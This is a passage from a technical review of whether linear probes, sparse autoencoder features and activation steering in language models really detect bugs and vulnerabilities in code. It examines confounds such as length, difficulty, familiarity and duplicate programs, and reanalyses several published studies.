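| Activation that the probe uses | Pooled AUC | Same-problem AUC |
|---|---|---|
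| Qwen3-Coder | | |
| End of the problem, before any code | 0.891 | 0.514 |
| Last token of the code | 0.895 | 0.620 |
| After a question about correctness | 0.886 | 0.553 |
| gpt-oss-20b | | |
| End of the problem, before any code | 0.720 | 0.524 |
| Last token of the code | 0.864 | 0.781 |
| After a question about correctness | 0.851 | 0.772 |

All programs for a problem share the same prompt, so a probe on the prompt should give them equal scores and get exactly 0.5. The small departures from 0.5 are presumably numerical noise, so differences of about 0.02 in this column are probably meaningless.

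For Qwen3-Coder, access to the code adds almost nothing to the pooled AUC. This is possible because a pooled AUC contains very few comparisons within a problem. If a share $w$ of the passing/failing pairs come from the same problem, then

$$\text{AUC}=w\,A_{\text{same}}+(1-w)\,A_{\text{different}}.$$

One of the Python test sets for Qwen3-Coder has 1,423 programs for 178 problems, so $w$ is below 1%. A probe that could only guess between two answers to the same problem would lose less than half a percentage point.

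The gpt-oss results are much better evidence that a probe can use information in the program. Difficulty can't produce a same-problem AUC of 0.77 or 0.78. The model's reasoning before it wrote the code can't explain the 0.772 either, because the model sees only the problem and the finished program when it is asked about correctness. However, the failing programs may differ from the passing ones in length or style. Campos and colleagues report no same-problem baseline for length, and most of this advantage disappears when the probe is tested on a new programming language.

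They also tested whether the spread of a model's answers indicates a problem's difficulty, using EigenScore, which measures how far apart the activations of several answers to one problem are. For Qwen3-Coder on LiveCodeBench, EigenScore was at chance (0.504) at predicting whether at least half of the answers would pass, while the correctness probe's average score reached 0.906. The probe therefore detects more about a problem than whether the model answers it inconsistently.

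### How predictable the code is

Familiarity is harder to measure than length. The usual proxy is the probability that a language model assigns to the text. For a program of $N$ tokens $t_1,\dots,t_N$, *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (2026) gives the average cross-entropy as

$$H=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(t_i\mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1}),$$

and perplexity as $e^H$. Both are high when the model gives low probability to the tokens that actually appear. With natural logarithms, a token with a probability of 0.9 contributes about 0.1 to the sum and one with a probability of 0.01 contributes about 4.6.

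The link between bugs and improbable code predates large language models. In *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code*, Ray, Hellendoorn and colleagues (2015) examined 8,296 bug-fixing changes in ten Java projects. They used an n-gram model, which predicts each token from the few tokens next to it, combined with a record of phrases that had recently appeared in nearby code. Buggy lines had higher entropy, meaning the model found them harder to predict, and their entropy dropped after programmers fixed them. Inspecting the least predictable lines first caught about as many bugs for the same effort as following the warnings of two established bug-finding tools.

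An n-gram model has no information about what a program should do, so these results show that a crude measure of familiarity can help find bugs. A probe that tracked only familiarity should therefore beat chance on many datasets. But Ray and colleagues wanted to locate faulty lines in the old version, so they left out changes that deleted no lines. Their data therefore lacks bugs fixed only by adding code, such as a missing check.

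*Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* applied the idea to neural models in 2023. For each token in a program, Dinh and colleagues calculated the gap between its probability and that of the model's most probable token at that position. In one example, the program contains `==`, with a probability of 0.01, but the most probable token is `!=`, at 0.95, so the gap is 0.94. They scored each line by its largest gap or by the average of its nonzero gaps, and chose the line with the highest score.

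Choosing the line by its probability gap found the altered line in about 82% of the examples in buggy-HumanEval, where each bug is one reversed operator. In buggy-FixEval, which consists of real submissions to programming contests, it found the expected line in about 53%. The second figure may be too low, because Dinh and colleagues took the expected line to be the first one where the rejected and accepted submissions differed in meaning, and the bug may be elsewhere. CodeGen-2B completed 7.2% of the programs correctly when another model rewrote the line chosen by probability gap, compared with 3.3% when the first differing line was rewritten.

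An improbable token also doesn't necessarily affect what the model writes next. Dinh and colleagues looked at examples that a model could complete correctly without the bug but not with it. In 90% of them, the model's most common completion was the same with and without the bug. The activations may therefore reflect that an operator is unexpected even when the model doesn't adjust its completion for the bug.

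### The limits of an average

Average token probability is a weak baseline for detecting a fault that occupies one token. Suppose a 40-token program has an average cross-entropy of 0.30, and a mutation replaces a token of probability 0.9 with one of probability 0.01. The average rises by $4.5/40$, to about 0.41. This rise would be easy to notice when comparing a program with its mutant, because nothing else has changed, but two independent solutions could differ by more than 0.11 only because one uses an unusual library or naming style.

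Average perplexity also depends on things unrelated to correctness. *Can Perplexity Serve as a Cognitive Signal for Code Understandability?* (2026) points out that a program's first tokens often look surprising only because little context precedes them, and that perplexity varies with the model and how it divides text into tokens. In *The Fools are Certain; the Wise are Doubtful* (2025), Shell had the highest perplexity of the languages tested for all 18 models. If a dataset mixes languages and the failing programs are disproportionately in one of them, perplexity can predict failure without measuring anything about bugs.

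A test for single-fault pairs should therefore include the largest token gap as well as the average.

### Probes against token probability

Recent work compares probes with likelihood but doesn't rule out familiarity as an explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues say the earlier correctness direction ranked correct programs above incorrect ones where the model's output probability did not. But that advantage came from the four-way choice, where authorship could help the probe.

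Beating token probability also doesn't make a probe independent of it, because the probe could have learned to prefer improbable programs.

Campos and colleagues use the probability of "Yes" as their confidence baseline, which measures the model's verdict and not how predictable the code is. However, they cite Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), who found that token probabilities barely separate passing from failing programs. This makes simple familiarity a less convincing explanation for probes on a model's own code. A model mostly picks tokens to which it gives fairly high probability, so its programs may differ little in predictability.

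But token probability is only one measure of familiarity. A program can consist of probable tokens and still combine them in a way that was rare in the model's training data. The model's activations could reflect that rarity even if the average token probability does not.

### What else the activations contain

A rival explanation also requires that the property is available to the probe. Researchers have shown this for code with diagnostic probing suites, which fit the same simple classifier to many known properties. Karmakar and Robbes (2021), in *What do pre-trained code models know about code?*, tested BERT, which was trained on English text, and three small models trained on code. The best probes identified which of five length ranges a program fell into with 76% accuracy (20% by guessing) and its cyclomatic complexity with 47% accuracy (10% by guessing). BERT was the best of the four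 models on length and close to the best on complexity.

*INSPECT* (Karmakar and Robbes, 2023) extended this to 15 properties and eight code models, with 10,000 Java methods for each property. The table shows a selection of the results, in per cent. To make the tasks comparable, the last column shows how much of the gap between chance and 100% the best code model closed.

| What the probe predicts | Chance | BERT | Best code model | Share of the distance |
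|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens, in five ranges | 20 | 81.3 | 88.5 | 86 |
| Deepest level of indentation | 20 | 59.5 | 64.7 | 56 |
| Exact cyclomatic complexity | 10 | 34.6 | 39.5 | 33 |
| Whether a data type is misspelled | 50 | 89.9 | 95.9 | 92 |
| Whether an assignment operator has replaced a comparison | 50 | 65.3 | 83.5 | 67 |
| Whether an identifier is swapped for another | 50 | 54.6 | 71.0 | 42 |
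| Whether a keyword is swapped for a similar one | 50 | 61.5 | 65.0 | 30 |

Probes recover length much more easily than most of the faults in the table. Only misspelled types are as easy, and spotting a misspelling takes no knowledge of programming. Probes can also recover indentation, even though Karmakar and Robbes removed tabs and line breaks from the code, so the probe must infer it from the structure. The 39.5% for complexity understates how useful this property could be to a bug probe, which would gain from even a rough estimate of which program is more complex, whereas the 39.5% is for the harder task of predicting the exact value.

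These properties also overlap. While designing the suite, Karmakar and Robbes found that a probe asked to estimate complexity on a continuous scale could score well just by giving high values to long methods. To reduce this effect, they had the probe sort methods into discrete, equally large categories instead.

The models in the suite had at most 223 million parameters, and most read the text in both directions. The probes used a summary token or its equivalent, which may have hidden local faults, such as the swapped variables that Troshin and Chirkova detected from the activation of the suspect variable itself.

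A bug probe doesn't necessarily use length and complexity just because they are available. One check is to score only programs that pass their tests. None of them contain the fault, so if the score still falls steadily as they get longer or more complex, the probe is responding to something other than the fault. The check works best among programs written for the same task, because differences in difficulty between tasks could also affect the score.

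### Names and comments that reveal the label

Sometimes the text itself reveals the label. A corrected function may carry a comment about the bug it used to have, and a function name can mark a program as flawed, as in the original Juliet programs. When a model writes the code, the explanation after the program may state that some case may not work, and a probe on the last token of the whole response has access to that remark.

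Researchers can remove comments and explanations and give variables neutral names. Karmakar and Robbes removed all comments before fitting their probes. If a probe is just as accurate without comments, they can't be the explanation. A drop in accuracy is harder to interpret, especially after renaming, because names help a model work out what the code is for, and neutral names could weaken a real fault signal. Campos and colleagues cite evidence that models asked to judge code react to edits as superficial as a renamed variable.

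Renaming must also treat correct and faulty programs alike, or it becomes a label itself, as rewriting only the mutants can.

### Copies on both sides of a split

A probe can also score well by memorising programs if copies appear in both the fitting data and the test data. Models often repeat a program when they answer the same problem many times. Campos and colleagues sampled ten programs for each problem and discarded duplicates, answers without code and programs that made the prompt too long. In one BigCodeBench test set of 456 problems, this left 4,533 of gpt-oss's 4,560 programs but only 3,240 of Qwen3-Coder's. Most of the 1,320 programs discarded for Qwen3-Coder were probably duplicates, because almost none of the answers on this benchmark were empty.

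Suppose that 29% of test programs have an exact copy in the fitting data and the probe has memorised all of them. If it classifies 60% of the other programs correctly, its measured accuracy is $0.29+0.71\times0.60$, or about 72%.

Near-copies can distort results in a similar way. Dinh and colleagues made several examples from each altered solution by cutting it off after different lines. An eight-line solution with a bug in line 3 gives five examples, each one line longer than the last. The dataset has 1,896 examples from 107 tasks, and three tasks supply 487 of them. A random split would put versions of the same bug in both the training and test sets. If the 82% for locating the altered line counts every example equally, those three tasks also have a large influence on it.

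The remedy is to split the data by task, so that all programs for a task are in either the training set or the test set. Campos and colleagues also keep a task's programs together across programming languages, because a translated solution in the training set could otherwise help the probe. Di Cicco's data has only one attempt per task, so the problem doesn't arise. For code from real projects, as in Wiryadi's security data, whole projects have to stay together.

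Splitting by task doesn't remove similar tasks with different numbers. It also doesn't control for difficulty, since an unseen task can still resemble other hard tasks, and it doesn't change what the model saw in its own training. A model may have memorised a HumanEval reference solution, and any edit to that solution will then look unfamiliar to the model, whether or not the edit is harmful.

### Control tasks with random labels

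John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to test whether a probe is learning a task by itself instead of finding the answer in the activations. In their version, each word gets a random label and keeps it wherever it appears. A probe can do well on such labels only by memorising which word has which label. The difference between its accuracy on the real task and on the control is its selectivity:

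$$\text{selectivity}=A_{\text{real}}-A_{\text{control}}.$$

A linear classifier with 4,096 weights can memorise any set of labels for up to 4,096 programs, as long as their activations are linearly independent. Accuracy on the training data is therefore almost meaningless when a study has only a few dozen pairs.

The method has to be adapted for whole programs because, unlike words, they do not recur in the test data if the split is clean. If every program gets its own random label, no probe can do better than 50% on new programs, so the control cannot measure memorisation. A more useful version would give random labels to something that recurs, such as the first library a program imports. If the probe learned these labels easily, it could also learn that programs with a certain import usually fail.

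Researchers can also easily test for copies by giving each distinct program a random label, which its copies share, and fitting the probe as usual. In the example above, with copies of 29% of the test programs in the fitting data, accuracy on the control would be $0.29+0.71\times0.50$, or about 65%, compared with 50% for a split without copies.

A control task can't detect a confound, though. For example, a bug probe that measures only program length might score 70% because faulty programs tend to be longer. It would score 50% on random labels, so its selectivity would be 20 points. Its accuracy would not come from memorisation, but the probe would still not detect bugs.

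### Baselines without activations

Researchers can test for confounds by fitting a second classifier on program length, token counts, token probability or the text itself, without the activations. If it does as well as the probe, the probe's accuracy is no evidence that activations add anything. In the study by Bui and colleagues, the text classifiers came fairly close to the probe for some models, even when they weren't given the task description.

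A probe that beats a text classifier may be detecting faults, or it may just measure style or difficulty better. A text classifier that never sees the task can't measure how hard it is, so a fair baseline for probes on several tasks would give the classifier the task description.

A more direct test would ask whether the probe's score $s$ still helps once the rival measures are in the model. With several attempts at each task $t$, one could fit

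$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_t+\beta_1n+\beta_2H+\beta_3s,$$

where $p$ is the probability that a program passes, $n$ is now the length of the program and $H$ its cross-entropy. The separate constant $\beta_t$ for each task absorbs difficulty. If $\beta_3$ is clearly positive for programs the probe was not fitted on, the probe adds information beyond the task, length and average token probability. Style and other properties missing from the equation could still explain it, and so could curved effects of length.

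None of the correctness-probe studies discussed here reports this analysis. Researchers who already have ten scored attempts per task could do it without new data.

### Matching programs, and what not to match

Matched sampling controls for length, difficulty and familiarity through the choice of test data. From a model's ten attempts at a task, the evaluator picks a passing and a failing program with nearly the same length and token probability, and tests the probe only on such pairs. A probe that detects only difficulty or length would then score about 50%. Matching is easier to understand than a regression and doesn't assume linear effects. However, it uses only tasks that the model solves on some attempts but not others, and many programs will have no good match. The result may not apply to tasks the model nearly always fails, where users most need a warning.

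Matching on program length or token probability can also remove the signal it is meant to test, because a bug can change both. A missing check can make a program shorter, and a wrong operator can make it less probable. Pairs matched on length would therefore contain few missing checks, and pairs matched on token probability would contain few faults to which the model assigns low probability. A probe that detects those faults would look worse than it is. The same problem affects $\beta_3$ in the regression. Holding difficulty and prompt length constant is safe because both are fixed before the model writes any code.

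Comparing a harmful edit with a harmless edit to the same program avoids this problem, provided that both have about the same token gap. If the probe's score then fell much further for the harmful edit, the unexpectedness of the edited token could not explain the difference.

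## Single features and changes made to the activations

A probe can find information in the activations that the model never uses to produce its output. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants a bug detector, but it limits what a probe can reveal about the model. Researchers have tried to address this by splitting activations into simpler parts, and by changing the activations to see how the output changes. So far, these changes have been imprecise. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tahimic and Cheng, 2025), shifting a small model's activations along a direction associated with correct code fixed 4% of its wrong programs and broke almost 15% of its correct ones.

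### Readable information and used information

Changing activations along a direction is known as steering. If $\hat v$ is the direction scaled to length one and $\gamma$ sets the strength, adding and removing the direction are

$$h\leftarrow h+\gamma\hat v\qquad\text{and}\qquad h\leftarrow h-(h\cdot\hat v)\,\hat v.$$

Researchers can add the direction to test whether it changes the model's behavior, or remove it to test whether that behavior depends on it. A large addition can push the activations far outside their usual range, so a change in behavior doesn't prove that the model relies on the direction in ordinary use.

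Yan and Yao compared the information that probes can read from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the information the model uses. They fed the model a safe and a vulnerable program for the same prompt, set the output of one attention head to zero, and measured how much the model's preference for the safe program changed. They repeated this for each of the 256 heads whose probes best separated safe from vulnerable code. A head's probe accuracy had almost no correlation with its effect on the model's preference (at most 0.072 in absolute value for any of the five types of flaw). The most influential head for each type ranked between 65th and 250th by probe accuracy.

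Testing only the top quarter of the heads narrows the range of accuracies, which would weaken any correlation. For path traversal, no head's probe reached 65% accuracy, so that ranking may be mostly noise. But steering gave a similar result. Steering the heads with the most accurate probes lowered the vulnerability rate by 14.6 points less than steering the heads with the largest measured effects. Steering with the probes' weight vectors also worked less well than steering with the mean difference.

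### Splitting activations into sparse features

A direction fitted on correct and faulty programs mixes together everything that differs between them. A sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that PtTrust uses to compress activations, tries to separate the parts without using labels. It rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, and these directions are its features. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used the form

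$$\hat h=b+\sum_i f_i(h)\,d_i,\qquad f_i(h)=\max(0,\;w_i\cdot h+c_i),$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $f_i(h)$ is its strength. Training minimises

$$\|h-\hat h\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(h)\,\|d_i\|.$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation. The second penalises active features, so most features have a strength of zero on any given token. Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained three such networks on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token.

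Because training uses no labels, a feature can't be fitted to the authorship or length differences in a bug dataset. But researchers still have to pick one feature out of thousands or millions. If they pick it by how well it separates correct from faulty programs, they can end up with a feature that tracks authorship or length instead of bugs.

The objective can also discard a faint fault signal. *SAGE* (2026), which presents a vulnerability detector built on a sparse autoencoder, argues that rebuilding the activation favours the dominant structure of the code over rare, weak signs of a flaw. Suppose a fault contributes an amount $a$ along a feature direction of length one that is at right angles to all the others. If the feature takes the value $f$, the loss is $(a-f)^2+\lambda f$, which is lowest at $f=a-\lambda/2$ if $a$ exceeds $\lambda/2$, and at $f=0$ otherwise. Templeton and colleagues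 set $\lambda$ to 5, so any contribution below 2.5 would disappear. On their scale, an activation of 4,096 numbers would have a typical length of 64, so a signal of almost 4% of that length could vanish from the features even if a linear probe could read it from the original activation.

### The code-error feature

In a dictionary of one million features, Templeton and colleagues found one that responds to errors in code. It activated on the misspelled name in a Python function that takes `left` and `right` but returns `left + rihgt`, and on similar mistakes in C and Scheme. It did not activate on the same misspelling in an English request for directions. It also activated on a division by zero and on a function call to repeat a message −1 times. The text that activated it also included array overflows, false assertions such as `1==2`, arguments of the wrong type, writes to a null pointer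 and programs that exit with an error code.

They then steered the model with this feature. When they set it to three times its maximum on a correct program, the model made up an error message. When they set it to minus five times its maximum on the misspelled program, the model gave the output the program would have produced without the misspelling. When the prompt also ended with a fresh input line, the model rewrote the function with the name spelled correctly, though this depended on the details of the prompt.

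The contrast with English prose counts against a simple familiarity explanation, since "rihgt" is an unusual string in both places. However, the examples differ in more than language. All the programs with the misspelling appear in terminal sessions, where a mistake usually leads to an error message, while the English sentence appears in a conversation. The feature may reflect that an error message is coming. That would explain the made-up message and the activity on error exit codes, which indicate a failure but need not be bugs. The call with −1 repetitions is evidence against this explanation, because Python would print nothing and report no error. A useful control would be a misspelling in a code comment, or a variable misspelled the same way throughout, as neither stops a program from working.

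Nearly all these errors can be recognised without knowing the task, which is a larger problem for the claim of a general error feature. None resembles the loop in HumanEval/121 that starts at 1 instead of 0. Templeton and colleagues say they have not shown that the feature covers all errors, and they suspect that many features represent different kinds of error. They also found it hard to measure how reliably a feature responds to text that fits its description. These examples were not chosen at random, and even ten successes on ten random errors would be compatible with a feature that misses about a quarter of all errors, because $0.74^{10}$ is about 5%.

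Labels can also mislead when they are based only on the examples that activate a feature most strongly. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to this practice because, when the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature is active, the text usually has nothing to do with the bridge. A reader replying to the post argued that if the code-error feature has other functions at lower strengths, removing it should damage other abilities. The published steering examples don't test this. Removing the feature would mean setting it to zero, its normal minimum, but they suppress it by setting it to minus five times its maximum.

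Another feature in the paper, relevant to logic errors, became active on functions that add numbers but not on functions that multiply. It was active even on a function that only calls another function to do the adding. When Templeton and colleagues raised its activation, the model reported the result of $1\times2$ as 3. The feature seems to track what a function computes. A bug that replaces multiplication with addition would change its activation, but the activation wouldn't show that the addition is wrong. To detect the error, the model would have to compare the addition with what the task requires.

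### Sparse features as a detector of Java bugs

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?*, Melo, Mamede and colleagues (2025) used many features at once. They ran faulty Java functions and their repaired versions through GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2B, and used existing sparse autoencoders to convert the activations into features. They kept the features whose strength changed most between the two versions, and trained a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) on them to label functions as faulty or repaired. For each dataset, they trained on a random 80% and tested on the rest.

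| Dataset | Faulty/repaired pairs | Functions in the test set | Reported F1 | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitBug-Java, recent bugs from GitHub | 90 | about 36 | 0.89 | Gemma 2B |
| Defects4J | 488 | about 195 | 0.76 | GPT-2 Small |
| HumanEval in Java, inserted bugs | 162 | about 65 | 0.67 | Gemma 2B |

The 89% that the abstract highlights comes from the smallest dataset, where one function changes the accuracy by almost three points. Melo, Mamede and colleagues tried every layer and several numbers of features but describe no validation set for choosing among them, so some of that score may be luck. The F1 of 0.67 on HumanEval is no better than calling every function faulty. Half the functions are faulty, so doing that would give a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of about 0.67.

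The baselines were nearest-neighbour and random-forest classifiers trained on word frequencies, and three fine-tuned models: GraphCodeBERT and two sizes of ModernBERT. The paper reports that the sparse features did better, but this is not a demanding comparison, because fine-tuning a large network on 144 functions, as in the GitBug-Java experiment, is unlikely to work well. The paper doesn't include a classifier on the original activations, which would have shown whether the autoencoder adds anything, and it reports no baseline for function length.

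Melo, Mamede and colleagues warn that their features may reflect superficial patterns such as token statistics, citing a finding that sparse autoencoders give similarly interpretable features on transformers with random weights. Running their method on an untrained Gemma would test this. In one of their illustrations, a GPT-2 feature is strongly active where a function joins the pieces of a database address, and the bug is a slash added in the wrong case. The repaired function joins nearly the same pieces. A feature for joining strings would be active in the same region without detecting the bug.

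### Steering towards correct programs

Tahimic and Cheng studied Gemma-2-2b on MBPP, where the model solves 29.9% of the problems. Like Di Cicco, they read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model has written any code that could contain a fault. They predicted success or failure using the features whose average strength differed most reliably between the two outcomes, and steered the model using features that were active much more often for one outcome than the other.

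They report that the failure feature detects failures reliably, with an F1 of 0.821, but that the success feature performs poorly. The last column below shows the score from always giving the same answer, at the reported pass rates.

| Prediction | F1 of the feature | F1 of always giving that answer |
|---|---|---|
| Failure, base model | 0.821 | 0.824 |
| Failure, instruction-tuned model | 0.772 | 0.762 |
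| Success, base model | 0.504 | 0.460 |

The failure feature has a higher F1 mainly because most programs fail; both features have an AUC of about 0.6. Tahimic and Cheng found that the failure F1 rose to 0.986 as they raised the temperature to 1.4, and took this as a sign of robustness. Predicting failure for every program would give the same F1 if about 97% of programs failed, which is plausible at such a high temperature.

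Steering with a success feature repaired 4.04% of the wrong programs and broke 14.66% of the correct ones. At the original pass rate of 29.9%, steering 1,000 programs would repair about 28 and break about 44, lowering the pass rate to about 28%. Tahimic and Cheng had chosen the steering strength that gave the most repairs, without counting the programs it broke. They suggest steering only when the failure feature flags a program. But that feature has a precision of 0.703 and a recall of 0.985, so it would also flag about 98% of the correct programs, and steering would still break nearly as many of them.

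The repairs appear to involve more than removing a single fault. In the paper's example, the model had written a one-line function that gives every character a count of zero. After steering, it wrote a completely new function that counts the characters with a loop. The feature most strongly promotes tokens for spaces, tabs and comment marks, which fits a feature for well-laid-out code better than one for the absence of bugs.

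Tahimic and Cheng also altered the model's weights so that it could no longer write to the success direction. This broke 83.6% of the working programs, compared with 19.0% when they did the same with a control feature unrelated to correctness. But the model then produced comments or empty text instead of code. The direction seems necessary for writing code at all, so the test doesn't show that it is specific to *correct* code.

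Removing the control feature repaired 5.5% of the wrong programs, more than removing a failure feature (2.2%) or steering towards success (4.04%). The comparison with steering is rough, because steering adds a direction instead of removing one. Some wrong programs may be so close to correct that almost any disturbance can fix them, so a small repair rate needs a matching control before it counts as evidence about the direction.

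### Steering towards secure programs

Steering for security has produced larger gains. Yu and colleagues turned their nine vulnerability probes into a steering method. The method applies every probe to the activation at each token and, if a probe indicates its type of flaw, adds a correction for that type. The corrections get weaker as the program gets longer. Yu and colleagues computed them in four ways, including the mean difference, the probe's weight vector and a small network that predicts a correction from the current activation. They measured security with CodeQL and functional correctness with HumanEval. The ranges in the table cover the four ways of computing corrections, and all figures are percentages.

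| Qwen2.5-Coder | Secure, no steering | Secure, steered | HumanEval, no steering | HumanEval, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 83.8 | 83.3–85.0 | 70.2 | 70.8–74.5 |
| 7B | 76.8 | 82.9–85.7 | 79.9 | 81.2–82.0 |
| 14B | 87.8 | 87.5–88.5 | 78.9 | 78.3–82.0 |

The abstract reports gains of 8.9 points in security and 2.1 on HumanEval for the 7B model, but these come from different methods. The method that gained 8.9 points in security gained only 1.3 on HumanEval. HumanEval has 164 tasks, so a gain of 2.1 points is three or four tasks. For the other two models, security hardly changed.

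The effect of the corrections depends on when and how strongly the method applies them. On the 7B model, adding the probe-weight corrections at every token, whether or not a probe indicated a flaw, lowered the HumanEval score from the unsteered 79.9% to 77.0%. Keeping them at full strength throughout lowered it to 69.6%.

Yu and colleagues also tried to make programs less secure by subtracting the corrections. On the 7B model, two of the four methods made them more secure instead, raising the rate from 76.8% to 78.9% and 80.4%. They think the corrections for different flaws may cancel when added together. Some of the gain from adding the corrections may also have little to do with their direction. Adding a random vector of the same length under the same conditions would give an estimate of how much.

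Yu and colleagues suggest that the HumanEval scores improved because code with more bugs is also more likely to be vulnerable. A direction for general quality would explain the improvement at least as well, because it could make code both more correct and more secure without representing either kind of fault.

Yan and Yao have some evidence against the simplest version of that explanation. Steering with a safety direction alone reduced vulnerabilities but often made the programs less correct, whereas a single direction for overall quality should have improved both. Adding a correctness direction at its own set of attention heads gave better results. Over five types of flaw, the combination lowered the vulnerability rate by an average of 26.9 points and raised correctness, as judged by GPT-4.1, by an average of 7.5 points. Correctness still fell for some types. For cross-site scripting, it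 dropped from 90.2% without steering to 82.3%, while the vulnerability rate fell from 54.9% to 3.9%.

### One direction for ten kinds of repair

In *Many Repairs, One Direction*, Lu, Jayasundara and colleagues (2026) built 48,000 more closely matched pairs of programs in four languages, covering ten categories of cryptographic misuse. The two programs in each pair differ in one cryptographic choice, such as a random versus a fixed key, or the hash function SHA-256 versus the broken SHA-1. In each of five models, adding one shared direction to the activations during generation raised the rate of secure choices by 5.3 to 15.0 percentage points.

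The shared direction also fits programs that Lu and colleagues held out. Between 89% and 98% of the repairs moved the activations in its direction, with an average cosine of 0.32 to 0.34. But this doesn't require the repairs to have much in common. If ten directions of length one are all at right angles, their average $m$ still has a cosine with each direction $u_i$ of

$$\frac{u_i\cdot m}{\|m\|}=\frac{1/10}{1/\sqrt{10}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{10}}\approx0.32.$$

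Within a language, repairs from different categories had an average cosine similarity of only 0.10 to 0.13, compared with 0.61 to 0.69 for repairs from the same category in different languages. The shared direction could therefore be largely a combination of ten separate repairs.

Lu and colleagues report that steering also helps with a category they left out when fitting the direction. A bundle of separate representations, one for each flaw, would not explain this, so some repairs must have something in common. For keys, salts and the starting values of encryption, the secure program uses a random value where the insecure one uses a constant, so leaving out one of these categories still leaves two with the same fix. In most of the other categories, the fix replaces an outdated or small value with a recommended one. The repairs could share a tendency to follow current security conventions,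 which is closer to a general property of good programs than to a representation of each flaw.

### Why better code fits both readings

Suppose the steering direction is again $v=\alpha a+\beta b$, with $a$ for faults and $b$ for general quality. If $P$ is the share of programs that pass their tests, a small step of strength $\gamma$ along $v$ changes it by about

$$\Delta P\approx\gamma\left(\alpha\frac{\partial P}{\partial a}+\beta\frac{\partial P}{\partial b}\right).$$

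An experiment that reports only $\Delta P$ measures the sum of two effects. The pass rate may rise because the model avoids particular faults, or because it writes like a better programmer and so makes fewer mistakes.

A successful intervention also does not show that a direction concerns faults. *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control* (2026) used mean-difference directions to change which programming language or library a model chose, sometimes against the instructions in the prompt. These directions concern preferences rather than faults, but switching to a library with safer defaults could still make the code more secure, even if the model does not represent any vulnerability.

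In a more selective experiment, researchers would ask the model to copy finished programs with and without steering, and would record what changes.

| Program and intervention | Direction reflects the fault | Direction reflects quality |
|---|---|---|
| Neat program with one wrong operator, direction added | The operator changes and the rest stays the same | Little changes |
| Clumsy program that works, direction added | Little changes | The code becomes tidier |
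| Neat program that works, direction subtracted | A fault appears in otherwise neat code | The code becomes clumsier and may also fail |

For HumanEval/121, steering would favour the fault reading if it produced a copy of the failing solution in which `range(1, len(lst), 2)` is changed to start at 0 and the loop, variable names and layout stay the same. This should happen much more often than without steering or with a random direction of the same length. The first row matters most because damage is easier to cause than repair. *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) likewise found it easier to steer models towards vulnerable code than towards secure code.

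Even a clean repair would leave some doubt about whether the direction represents the fault, because it might instead make the model check its work more carefully. It would help to apply the direction only at the tokens of the faulty expression, then only at an unrelated expression, and compare the results. The effect of a general tendency to check should depend less on where the direction is applied.

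The closest published result is from Claude 3 Sonnet. When the code-error feature was suppressed at an extreme strength, the model changed `rihgt` to `right` and left the rest of the function as it was. This is the selective pattern, but it is only one example, and anyone could correct the misspelling without knowing what the function was for.
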